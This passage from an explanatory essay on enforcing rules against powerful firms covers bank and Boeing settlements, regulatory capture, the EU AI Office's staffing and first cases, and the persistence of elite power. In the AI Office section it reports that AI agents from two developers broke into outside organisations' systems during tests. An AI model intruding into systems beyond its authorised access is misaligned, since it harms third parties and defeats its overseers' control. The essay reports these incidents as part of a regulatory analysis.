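Prosecutors face a similar choice when a large bank commits a crime. In December 2012, HSBC admitted to the US Justice Department that it had failed to keep proper controls against money laundering. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had passed at least $881 million through its American bank. Some deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash in a single day at Mexican branches, using boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. The American bank had rated Mexico low-risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. HSBC had also moved money for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions.

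HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profit for 2012. It also signed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions for a set period. They dropped the charges in December 2017, and no HSBC executive faced prosecution.

Prosecutors had considered a tougher outcome. If a US bank is convicted of money laundering, regulators must hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter, and they may hold one if it is convicted of having weak controls. *Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, drew largely on internal Treasury records. It found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, but that senior officials, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled it because they feared for the financial system.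 Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve to warn of the danger to financial stability.

Holder had said something similar in public in March 2013, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some institutions were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later, he told a House committee that no bank was too big to jail and that people had misunderstood him. The staff report accused him of misleading Congress. The report came from the opposing party in an election year, but the Treasury records and Holder's own Senate testimony point to the same conclusion.

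The officials were not necessarily wrong. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should consider harm to innocent employees and shareholders, and Holder had written the 1999 memorandum that set this out. But large banks can also read the policy, and may expect prosecutors to hesitate before charging them.

### Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Officials who feared charging a large company often had Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms and audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors charged it in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients left, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction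 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little of the firm remained.

The court fined Arthur Andersen only $500,000. The firm collapsed because an auditor's business depends on its reputation, and because a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Most companies are less vulnerable to a conviction. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Prosecutors may have charged only the companies they expected to survive, so his finding doesn't show that any company could survive a conviction. Still, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to US crimes in 2014 and kept their American licences because regulators chose not to revoke them.

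Andersen's collapse also weakened the threat of prosecuting another big accounting firm. When prosecutors investigated KPMG in 2005 for selling illegal tax shelters, only four such firms remained, and a conviction might have left three. KPMG paid $456 million and got a deferred prosecution agreement.

Boeing broke such an agreement, which it had made after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but about 70% of this was compensation to airlines, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million.

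Two days before Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department expired, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the deal, partly over how it would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025, the department instead offered not to prosecute if Boeing paid another $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spent $455 million on safety and compliance. Boeing could also hire its own compliance consultant in place of a monitor. The judge criticised the agreement but dismissed the case that November, saying he had no authority to refuse.

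The Justice Department argued that a settlement was more certain than a trial. But Boeing is one of the two main makers of large passenger jets and a major supplier to the US military, and a conviction could have complicated its government contracts. A deferred prosecution agreement relies on the threat of later prosecution, so it only postpones the credibility problem, since a company too important to convict in 2021 will probably still be too important in 2024.

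### The case for settling

Law professor Brandon Garrett has collected data on how federal prosecutors treat companies. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), he found that most convicted companies were small, while large public companies often got deferred or non-prosecution agreements. In a later article covering 2001 to 2014, he found that prosecutors had charged individual officers or employees in only 104 of 306 such cases (34%). These figures fit the idea that size protects a company, but large companies also cooperate more, hire better lawyers and may commit different offences.

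Supporters of settlements reply that an agreement can reform a company without putting innocent people out of work. HSBC's American bank, for example, increased its full-time anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 by May 2012. HSBC's settlement also put a monitor inside the bank for five years and delayed part of senior executives' bonuses. But most of the hiring came before the settlement, while prosecutors could still have charged the bank. Bank records leaked in 2020 showed that, while on probation, HSBC moved millions of dollars for an investment scheme after learning that it was fraudulent.

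Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of major corporate settlements with the Justice Department involved companies that had settled with it before. This is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the same companies would have reoffended after a conviction. Settlements seem able to improve companies' compliance departments, but less able to deter other large companies, which can see that a serious crime costs a few weeks' profit and that top executives keep their jobs.

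### Making the punishment cheaper to carry out

Backward induction also suggests the cure. The operator must lower the cost of punishing the firm until it would actually go through with it.

Suppose the operator chooses a narrower penalty, banning the firm from speculative trading but letting it keep delivering electricity. This costs the public $20 million and the firm $60 million, and still prevents the future breaches worth $100 million. The operator now gains $80 million by carrying out the threat, and the firm's expected penalty is 0.1 × (50 + 60) = $11 million, just above its gain. New York's financial regulator took a similar approach to BNP Paribas in 2014, suspending dollar payments for the parts of the bank most involved in breaking sanctions and giving customers several months to prepare.

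**Orderly closure.** A regulator can take a business from its owners and keep it running. For example, an administrator could operate a power company's plants while its shareholders lose their profits. Large banks have to prepare plans for this, in which shareholders lose everything, some debt becomes equity and the branches stay open. The Swiss authorities had such a plan for Credit Suisse but chose a merger instead. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. A plan that officials are afraid to use in a crisis won't deter firms beforehand, so designers should check whether anyone has ever carried it out on a firm as large as the scheme's largest participants.

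**Capital.** International rules require 29 of the world's most important banks to hold extra capital, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025). The Swiss government wants UBS to hold roughly $20 billion more. Capital absorbs losses before creditors or taxpayers do, so a bank with plenty of it can survive a larger fine. It does little to make closing the bank a practical punishment, because customers would still lose their services.

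The threat to jail or ban a manager is credible even against the largest company, because someone else can do the job and the public loses very little. But personal liability is hard to prove, because responsibility in a large company is spread over many people. Prosecutors charged only one person over the Boeing 737 MAX, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Since 2016, Britain has tried to reduce this problem by requiring banks to name in advance the senior manager responsible for each area.

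If reserve power plants can replace a suspended firm's output, cutting the cost of suspension from $400 million to $80 million, suspending the firm becomes worthwhile. The firm then obeys, so the reserve plants stand idle and someone will propose closing them to save money. Closing them would raise the cost of suspension back to $400 million.

Size limits keep firms from becoming too large to punish, but give up any advantages of scale. They are also vulnerable to the same pressure as other rules. US law stops a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but exempts purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase, already above the limit, used the exemption to buy First Republic in May 2023.

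Narrow penalties and personal liability look like the best places to start, because neither requires officials to be brave during a crisis.

### Enforcers with too few staff

An enforcer may also fail to punish firms because it has too few staff. Suppose the operator sees every breach but can pursue only two firms a year, and each firm gains $10 million from a breach and risks the $50 million fine. If n firms break the rule, each has a 2/n chance of being punished. The fine deters them as long as that chance is at least 0.2, which means up to ten offenders. With eleven or more, each firm gains more from the breach than it expects to lose in fines. The same staff and fine can therefore lead to either no cheating or cheating by every firm.

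In *When Brute Force Fails* (2009), the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman proposed concentrating enforcement on a few offenders and announcing this in advance. If the operator can pursue only two firms at a time but publishes the order in which it will pursue them all, the first two know they are next and obey. The staff can then turn to the next two, which obey for the same reason, and so on down the list.

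The method fails if the firm at the top of the list can keep the staff busy for years, since a rich company can withstand such a delay far more easily than a small enforcer can. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2024 that Intel didn't have to pay it, though by then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct.

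### The EU AI Office's first cases

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, now faces this problem. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers, order them to withdraw models, demand documents, test models with access to their source code and require developers to reduce risks (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Before then, it had to rely on developers volunteering access (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

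About 35 people work on enforcement, according to Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that there are 145 staff in total, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Counting the safety team's work as enforcement would roughly double Touzet's figure. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

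Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models resembles Kleiman's. The Office began more broadly, sending information requests in August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

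It has since focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

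On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or, if delayed, in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Two days later, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

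The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and lawyers have questioned whether it applies to something that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Losing that argument in court would use up scarce staff time at a small office and show other developers what the law doesn't cover.

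Politics also makes punishment harder. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Withdrawing a model would also hurt European businesses that use it, much as suspending the power company would hurt its customers. Fining the developer avoids that harm, so a fine is a more believable threat than withdrawal. Penalties for missing or misleading answers may be more believable still, because the Office can prove these violations largely from the company's own reply.

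The Commission's guidance, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". Talks take few resources, which suits a small office, and can fix problems faster than a court case. It is also too early to conclude from the lack of fines that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a case against X in December 2023 and didn't fine the company until December 2025. But the AI Act also lets the Commission close a case by making a developer's promises legally binding. Given the Boeing case, the Office would be wise to decide in advance what it will do if a developer breaks those promises, and to choose a penalty it would be willing to impose.

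## Checking who can change the rules

Besides breaking the rules, a firm can try to change them or stop somebody else from tightening them. Suppose the market operator proposes extra inspections that would raise the probability of detecting the banned bidding practice from 0.1 to 0.3. At present, a firm that breaks the ban gains $10 million a year and expects to pay $5 million in fines, so it comes out $5 million ahead. With the extra inspections, its expected fines would rise to $15 million a year, and it would do better to obey. Blocking the proposal for ten years is therefore worth $50 million to the firm, or about $39 million if it discounts future profits at 5% a year.

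The breach costs the market's customers $10 million a year, twice what the firm makes from it after fines. But each of the 5 million customers loses only $2 a year, and few would read a consultation paper on market surveillance to save $20 over ten years.

### Why concentrated interests outbid the public

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the customers probably won't organise even if they know about the breach. Every customer benefits from the extra inspections whether or not they helped to campaign for them, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others, which is known as the *free-rider problem*. If one customer in a hundred gave $5, the campaign would raise $250,000. The firm doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the whole $5 million a year. Even if five firms shared the benefit, they could easily see which of them hadn't contributed.

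Stigler (1971) built a theory of politics on this difference, which ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson, in *The theory of economic regulation*. Voters choose a party once every few years and on every issue at once, so they have little reason to study any single rule. A representative who denies favours to ten industries will face all ten working to elect somebody else. Votes from people who mildly dislike one of the favours won't make up the loss, because hardly anybody votes on an issue such as oil quotas. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit.

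The theory also explains why industries often ask for rules instead of cash. US oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although Stigler estimated that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. Anyone looking for signs of capture should therefore check licence requirements, quotas and exemptions as well as subsidies.

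Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and were less threatened by trucks, and where more roads had good surfaces. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but the effect of road surfaces fits a public-interest explanation just as well, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. Stigler also tested the theory on when states began to license 11 occupations, but called the results "not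 robust".

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why industries rarely get everything they want. Suppose a politician sets a regulated price x. The industry's profit is R(x), and the politician's support is V(x, R), which falls as the price rises and increases with the industry's profit. The price that wins the most support satisfies

V_R × R′(x) = −V_x

where V_R and V_x are the changes in support from a little more profit and a slightly higher price. Since V_x is negative and V_R is positive, R′(x) must be positive, so the industry would still earn more if the price went up. The politician stops short of the monopoly price because, close to that price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases customers.

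A compromise of this kind could leave the bidding ban ineffective. If the operator raised the chance of detection to 0.15, it could announce a 50% improvement, and the firm's annual profit from the breach would fall to $2.5 million. But the firm would continue the breach, because the fine doesn't deter anyone until the chance of detection reaches 0.2.

Large firms can gain from strict rules. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer. Compliance was expensive, and many smaller banks left the market. A firm may lobby for tougher regulation because its rivals can't afford to comply.

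### Money, jobs, information and outlook

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) uses a 1999 survey of firms in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to study *state capture*, in which firms pay for the laws they want. The paper distinguishes this from influencing laws without payment and from bribing officials, such as inspectors, to bend existing laws. Large, established firms with ties to the state tended to have influence already, and the firms that paid were mainly newer competitors. They often paid for things the state should have provided to everybody, such as secure property rights. Their payments brought them faster growth only in countries where state capture was widespread, and in those countries the business sector grew about ten percentage points less over three years.

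Countries where firms buy laws also tend to have weak courts and half-finished reforms, which may explain part of the slower growth. Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev found no significant effect of capture on total growth in Russia's regions. But they found that as capture increased, productivity, sales and investment fell at firms without political influence, and regional governments collected less tax. The harm to these firms is therefore better established than the harm to the whole economy.

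Firms in richer countries more often offer officials jobs. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010) measured the value of political contacts by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had been US congressional staff, using records from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months, and revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. If the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, the drop was 36%. The lobbyists knew as much about government as before, so clients had apparently been paying for access. The data don't show whether access got the clients better laws.

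Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, come closer to showing what a firm receives from examiners it later hires. They linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that went on to hire them. They also granted more patents to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might have hoped for a job too, and the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Applications reach examiners more or less at random, so the examiners can't have picked easy cases. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that examiners lowered their standards.

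In contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on other agencies that found no sign of capture among bank examiners, and a study in which law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator hired its harsher prosecutors. An official can impress a future employer by being good at the job, and for a prosecutor that may mean being tough. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues that the effects vary between agencies. A designer should ask what officials would have to do to get hired by the firms they regulate.

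Influence through information or a shared outlook is harder to measure because it need not involve payments or jobs. Moss and Carpenter summarise work on both in the *Conclusion* to a 2014 book on capture. Nolan McCarty's chapter of the book models a regulator who wants to serve the public but has to rely on firms for information because they understand their complex industry better. The firms can use this to their advantage, though the result may still be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. James Kwak's chapter describes *cultural capture*, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that its preferred policy is best for everyone. Dismissing corrupt officials would not help with either problem. AI regulators are probably exposed to both, since developers know far more about their models than anybody else does,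 and regulators and developers recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Proving that capture happened

Carpenter and Moss (2014) open *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with the objection that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They blame a habit that goes back to Stigler, who recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher can always find winners and conclude that they were behind it.

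In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission, which regulated American broadcasting, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to new stations. Historians often blamed existing broadcasters, who wanted to keep competitors out, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the records and found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected reception.

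Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a consistent shift in the industry's favour that the industry itself intended and brought about. Somebody who alleges capture should therefore

- explain what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict,
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry meant to cause this shift and did enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

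Suppose the market operator drops its plan to raise detection to 0.3 after meeting the firm's lobbyists. The second and third parts of the test may be easy to satisfy, but the strength of the capture allegation also depends on whether the extra inspections were worth their cost. If they would have cost $12 million a year and saved customers $10 million, the operator had a good reason to drop the plan regardless of what the lobbyists wanted. The allegation is much stronger if they would have cost $1 million.

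New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting it. The board controlled which airlines could fly which US routes, and according to Stigler it admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1971. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of the industry's role incomplete.

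They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. If a rule has benefits B and costs K, and capture wastes a further C, the capture is *weak* when B − K − C is positive and *strong* when it is negative. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and that most captured rules need to be fixed more than they need to be repealed.

This is a sensible standard for accusing an agency, but a designer can take precautions on weaker evidence. For the bidding ban, it is enough to know that the firm would pay up to $50 million for a rule change and that somebody could sell it one. Influence through conversation and shared assumptions also leaves few records, so a lack of proof is only modest evidence that an agency is independent.

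### Buying the votes

The case of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, requires no inference about motive. Members could vote to change the project's software, with votes in proportion to their deposits. A two-thirds majority could adopt an emergency change one day after somebody proposed it, and the software then carried it out automatically.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it in the Beanstalk project to gain a two-thirds majority of votes, and approved a proposal that handed over the project's funds. The attacker repaid the loan within the same transaction, which took seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept somewhat under half of that.

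Someone who buys a majority of an ordinary company and strips its assets destroys the value of their own shares. The Beanstalk attacker held the votes too briefly to suffer such a loss. When votes are for sale, a designer should therefore compare the value the votes control with the cost of holding them for as long as the rules require. That cost may be almost nothing even if buying the votes would cost a billion dollars. Beanstalk's one-day wait gave members little protection because the attacker could acquire the votes at the end of it.

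### A technology that nobody uses

A firm may also be able to change the rules without votes, payments or lobbyists. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied markets in which people let AI models bargain, trade and persuade for them. They used about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models, taken from an earlier project that compared the models' behavior. In their analysis, two participants, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to represent them. A regulator then sets the market's rules, such as how many rounds of offers to allow, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

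In one bargaining example, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Under the fairest rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which both of them may use. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator can keep fairness at 0.990 by changing the rules. Neither participant wants to use the new model under the changed rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob earns 0.46. Alice has gained from a model that nobody uses, because the regulator changed the rules to avoid the larger drop in fairness that its use would have caused. Shapira and colleagues call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

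They compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 such releases. Many releases made one participant better off and the other worse off, and in some settings up to about three in ten of these opposing shifts were Poisoned Apples. Letting the regulator ban models made the problem worse at first. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the share of Poisoned Apples among these shifts rose from 25.0% to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. The regulator then chooses the best combination of rules and bans, and a new release can change that combination even if the regulator bans a different model. The share eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

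Nobody has observed the effect in a real market. The simulated regulator knows the outcome under every set of rules and will change them for a tiny improvement, whereas a real one has less information and moves more slowly. The analysis also takes model releases as given, so it doesn't show that a developer could predict which model would move the rules in its favour. Still, the effect is probably more than a theoretical curiosity, because the models are real and the data were collected for other purposes. A regulator could make such manipulation harder by changing rules only for a substantial improvement and by first checking who would gain.

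### AI laws and the 2026 elections

An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for the most serious violations, but the final law limited them to $1 million. New York legislators passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A deal with the governor then reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

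Technology companies, which benefit from lower penalties, lobbied on both bills. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, so legislators may have thought that only a bill with a weak penalty would become law. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of bargain. Whether it was capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense depends partly on whether the governors would have signed the bills with their original penalties if industry had not pressured them, which is hard to know.

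The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027 for most of these systems and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Policy then moved in their direction. However, the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were late, and the Commission gave this as a reason for the delay. Enforcing the rules without those standards might not have served the public either.

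In the United States, AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. The campaign group Leading the Future favours light national rules over separate state laws. Its Federal Election Commission filings for 2025 list $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, and about the same from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

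The industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups that favoured AI safety did well, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the Blue Tsunami Means for AI Policy* (November 2026). These results suggest that money does not reliably buy policy. The article also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

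This is good evidence against the simplest version of capture theory, in which the bigger spender wins, but weaker evidence that the industry lacks influence. Transformer found that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results may mostly reflect the Democrats' large victory. Anthropic's donation also means AI companies were funding both sides of the argument.

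A scattered public also has the most power in elections, especially when an issue is in the news. Moss and Carpenter cite the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry, after national reporting on Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State. AI had become a similarly prominent issue by November 2026, as voters worried about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But far fewer people will follow the drafting of a penalty clause. An industry that loses the election can still get a favourable definition of "violation" written into the law, and that definition may affect its expected fines more than whether the law passes.

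### Safeguards and what they cost

**Supermajorities.** Suppose a committee of nine sets the market's rules, and changes need a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. A firm must then win over six members instead of five to weaken a ban, but only four instead of five to block a stricter one. A supermajority protects whatever rule is already in place, which in our example is the one the firm likes. The operator could require six votes to weaken a rule and only five to strengthen it, but a mistaken rule would then be hard to remove, and members would argue about which changes count as weakening.

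**Delays.** A gap between proposing a change and adopting it gives customers and journalists time to notice. If votes can be bought, the rules should count only votes that members held before the proposal appeared, so that a buyer has to own them for the whole period and risk losing money on them. Delay also holds up good changes. Waiting six months to raise detection to 0.3 would cost customers $5 million and give the firm six more months to lobby. Delay does more harm when technology changes quickly. In simulations by Shapira and colleagues, 43% to 53% of model releases left the regulator with rules that were no longer the best available. One compromise is to let the operator tighten a rule at once, but have the change lapse after a few months unless the committee confirms it.

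**Cooling-off periods.** Many governments ban officials from lobbying or working for regulated firms for a year or two after they leave. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think such bans could work well against lobbying, because contacts lose their value once the politician leaves office. But the bans need to cover more than registered lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10% to 20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering as lobbyists.

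A one-year ban would make it harder to recruit examiners. US patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice. The ban could therefore cost an examiner with a law degree $56,000 or more, and the patent office would have to raise salaries or accept weaker applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend a ban, both for this reason and because the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder. A cheaper remedy might be to stop officials from deciding cases that involve firms where they are likely to apply, although the patent data suggest that there could be many such firms.

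**Funded opponents.** A small compulsory levy solves the customers' free-rider problem. Ten cents a year from each of the 5 million customers would raise $500,000, enough for a few analysts and lawyers to argue the customers' case whenever the operator considers a change. The firm could still outspend them, but they wouldn't need to match its budget if the main problem was that the operator had heard only one side. Moss and Carpenter describe several existing and proposed versions of this idea, including official consumer representatives, academic advisory boards and "devil's advocates" assigned to challenge the prevailing view inside agencies. The last two may also help against cultural capture, which bans on gifts and jobs don't address.

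Opponents slow decisions and can develop interests of their own. Daniel Schwarcz, in another chapter of the book, finds that consumer representatives need a clear common purpose, expertise and legitimacy to be effective. They also need a secure income. If the operator can cut the advocate's budget every year, the firm can lobby for a cut instead of a weaker ban, and will probably meet less resistance. The levy that funds the advocate should therefore be at least as hard to change as the ban.

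## Comparing formal authority with actual power

Consumer advocates, delays and supermajorities protect the bidding ban only while the firm has to respect the result. The operator has *de jure* power under its statute, meaning power that laws and offices assign. The firm has *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, force, organisation or being indispensable. Changing a rule shifts de jure power immediately but may leave de facto power unchanged.

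### Buying back lost authority

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models what a group does after a reform takes away its formal authority. A small elite of employers faces a much larger number of citizens. In each period, the side with more total power decides whether labour markets are competitive or hold wages down, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

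The elite's power is φ times what it spends on lobbying, bribery or violence. The citizens' power is a random amount ω, because they only sometimes manage to organise. In a democracy, they also have a fixed advantage η. Citizens could spend money too, but the gain from better rules is spread so thinly among them that none does. If each of M elite members spends x, the elite wins with probability F(φMx − η) in a democracy and F(φMx) in a nondemocracy, where F is the cumulative distribution of ω.

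Each member goes on spending until another dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

φ × f(φMx − η) × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

Here f is the density of ω, so φf is how much one more dollar raises the chance of winning. ΔR is the gain from low wages now, and βΔV is the discounted gain from starting the next period in a nondemocracy. The same gain is at stake under either regime, so φMx − η must have the same value in both. Each member therefore spends η/(φM) more in a democracy, and low-wage rules are equally likely under both regimes. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*.

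In a one-period model of the bidding market, blocking the stricter inspections for ten years is worth $50 million to the firm. Suppose a reform gives customers an advantage equal to h million dollars of lobbying. The firm is certain to lose if it spends h million dollars or less on lobbying. If it spends x million, where x is greater than h, it wins with probability 1 − e^(−(x − h)/10).

| Customers' advantage (h) | Firm's best spending | Chance that it blocks the inspections | Expected gain after spending |
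|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16.1 million | 80% | $23.9 million |
| $5 million | $21.1 million | 80% | $18.9 million |
| $20 million | $36.1 million | 80% | $3.9 million |
| $25 million | $0 | 0% | $0 |

Reforms worth $5 million or $20 million make the firm poorer without changing the chance of inspections. A reform worth $25 million makes the firm give up. The full model has the same threshold, but below it a stronger democratic advantage raises the elite's chance of control, because the elite spends more to avoid expensive democratic periods in the future.

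Exact invariance depends on special assumptions. The elite's money must work equally well in both regimes, each extra dollar must cost the same as the last, and democracy must add a fixed amount to the citizens' power. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the reform. In another version of the model, political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets its preferred economic rules even more often than it would in a nondemocracy, a pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson call *captured democracy*.

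So the model gives a designer reason to ask what the losing side can still buy and whether the reform also reduces its incentive to buy it. It doesn't show that reforms usually fail.

### The American South after 1865

The main historical case comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006). Before the Civil War, income per head in the South was about 70% of the national level, and the economy relied on slaves growing cotton. The war ended slavery, and constitutional amendments gave Black men citizenship and the vote. But the landowners kept their land, their education and their ability to organise. They blocked proposals to give land to freed slaves, and they regained political control after the last federal troops left in 1877. Literacy tests, poll taxes and violence then kept Black citizens from voting, while other laws made it hard for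 workers to leave for better pay. As late as the 1940s, Southern income per head was about half the national level.

Although the Fifteenth Amendment already forbade states from denying the vote because of race, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

The case fits the model's main idea better than it fits exact invariance. Slavery didn't come back, and sharecroppers had some freedoms slaves lacked, so landowners offset only part of the reform. They also used their de facto power to take back de jure power, so the South after about 1900 looks more like a return to nondemocracy than a captured democracy. The model also leaves out the federal government, although the timing suggests that federal troops had been holding the landowners back. This is a single case, and it helped inspire the model, so it can't test the model very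 severely. War damage and dependence on cotton would also have kept the South poor.

How the system ended is somewhat better evidence. Mechanical cotton picking reduced what landowners gained from cheap labour (R in the model). Black workers moved north, the civil rights movement organised, and the federal government intervened, all of which made intimidation less effective (φ). The system ended when these changes came together, after 80 years in which the formal right to vote had achieved little by itself.

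### Why a strong party's promise is worth little

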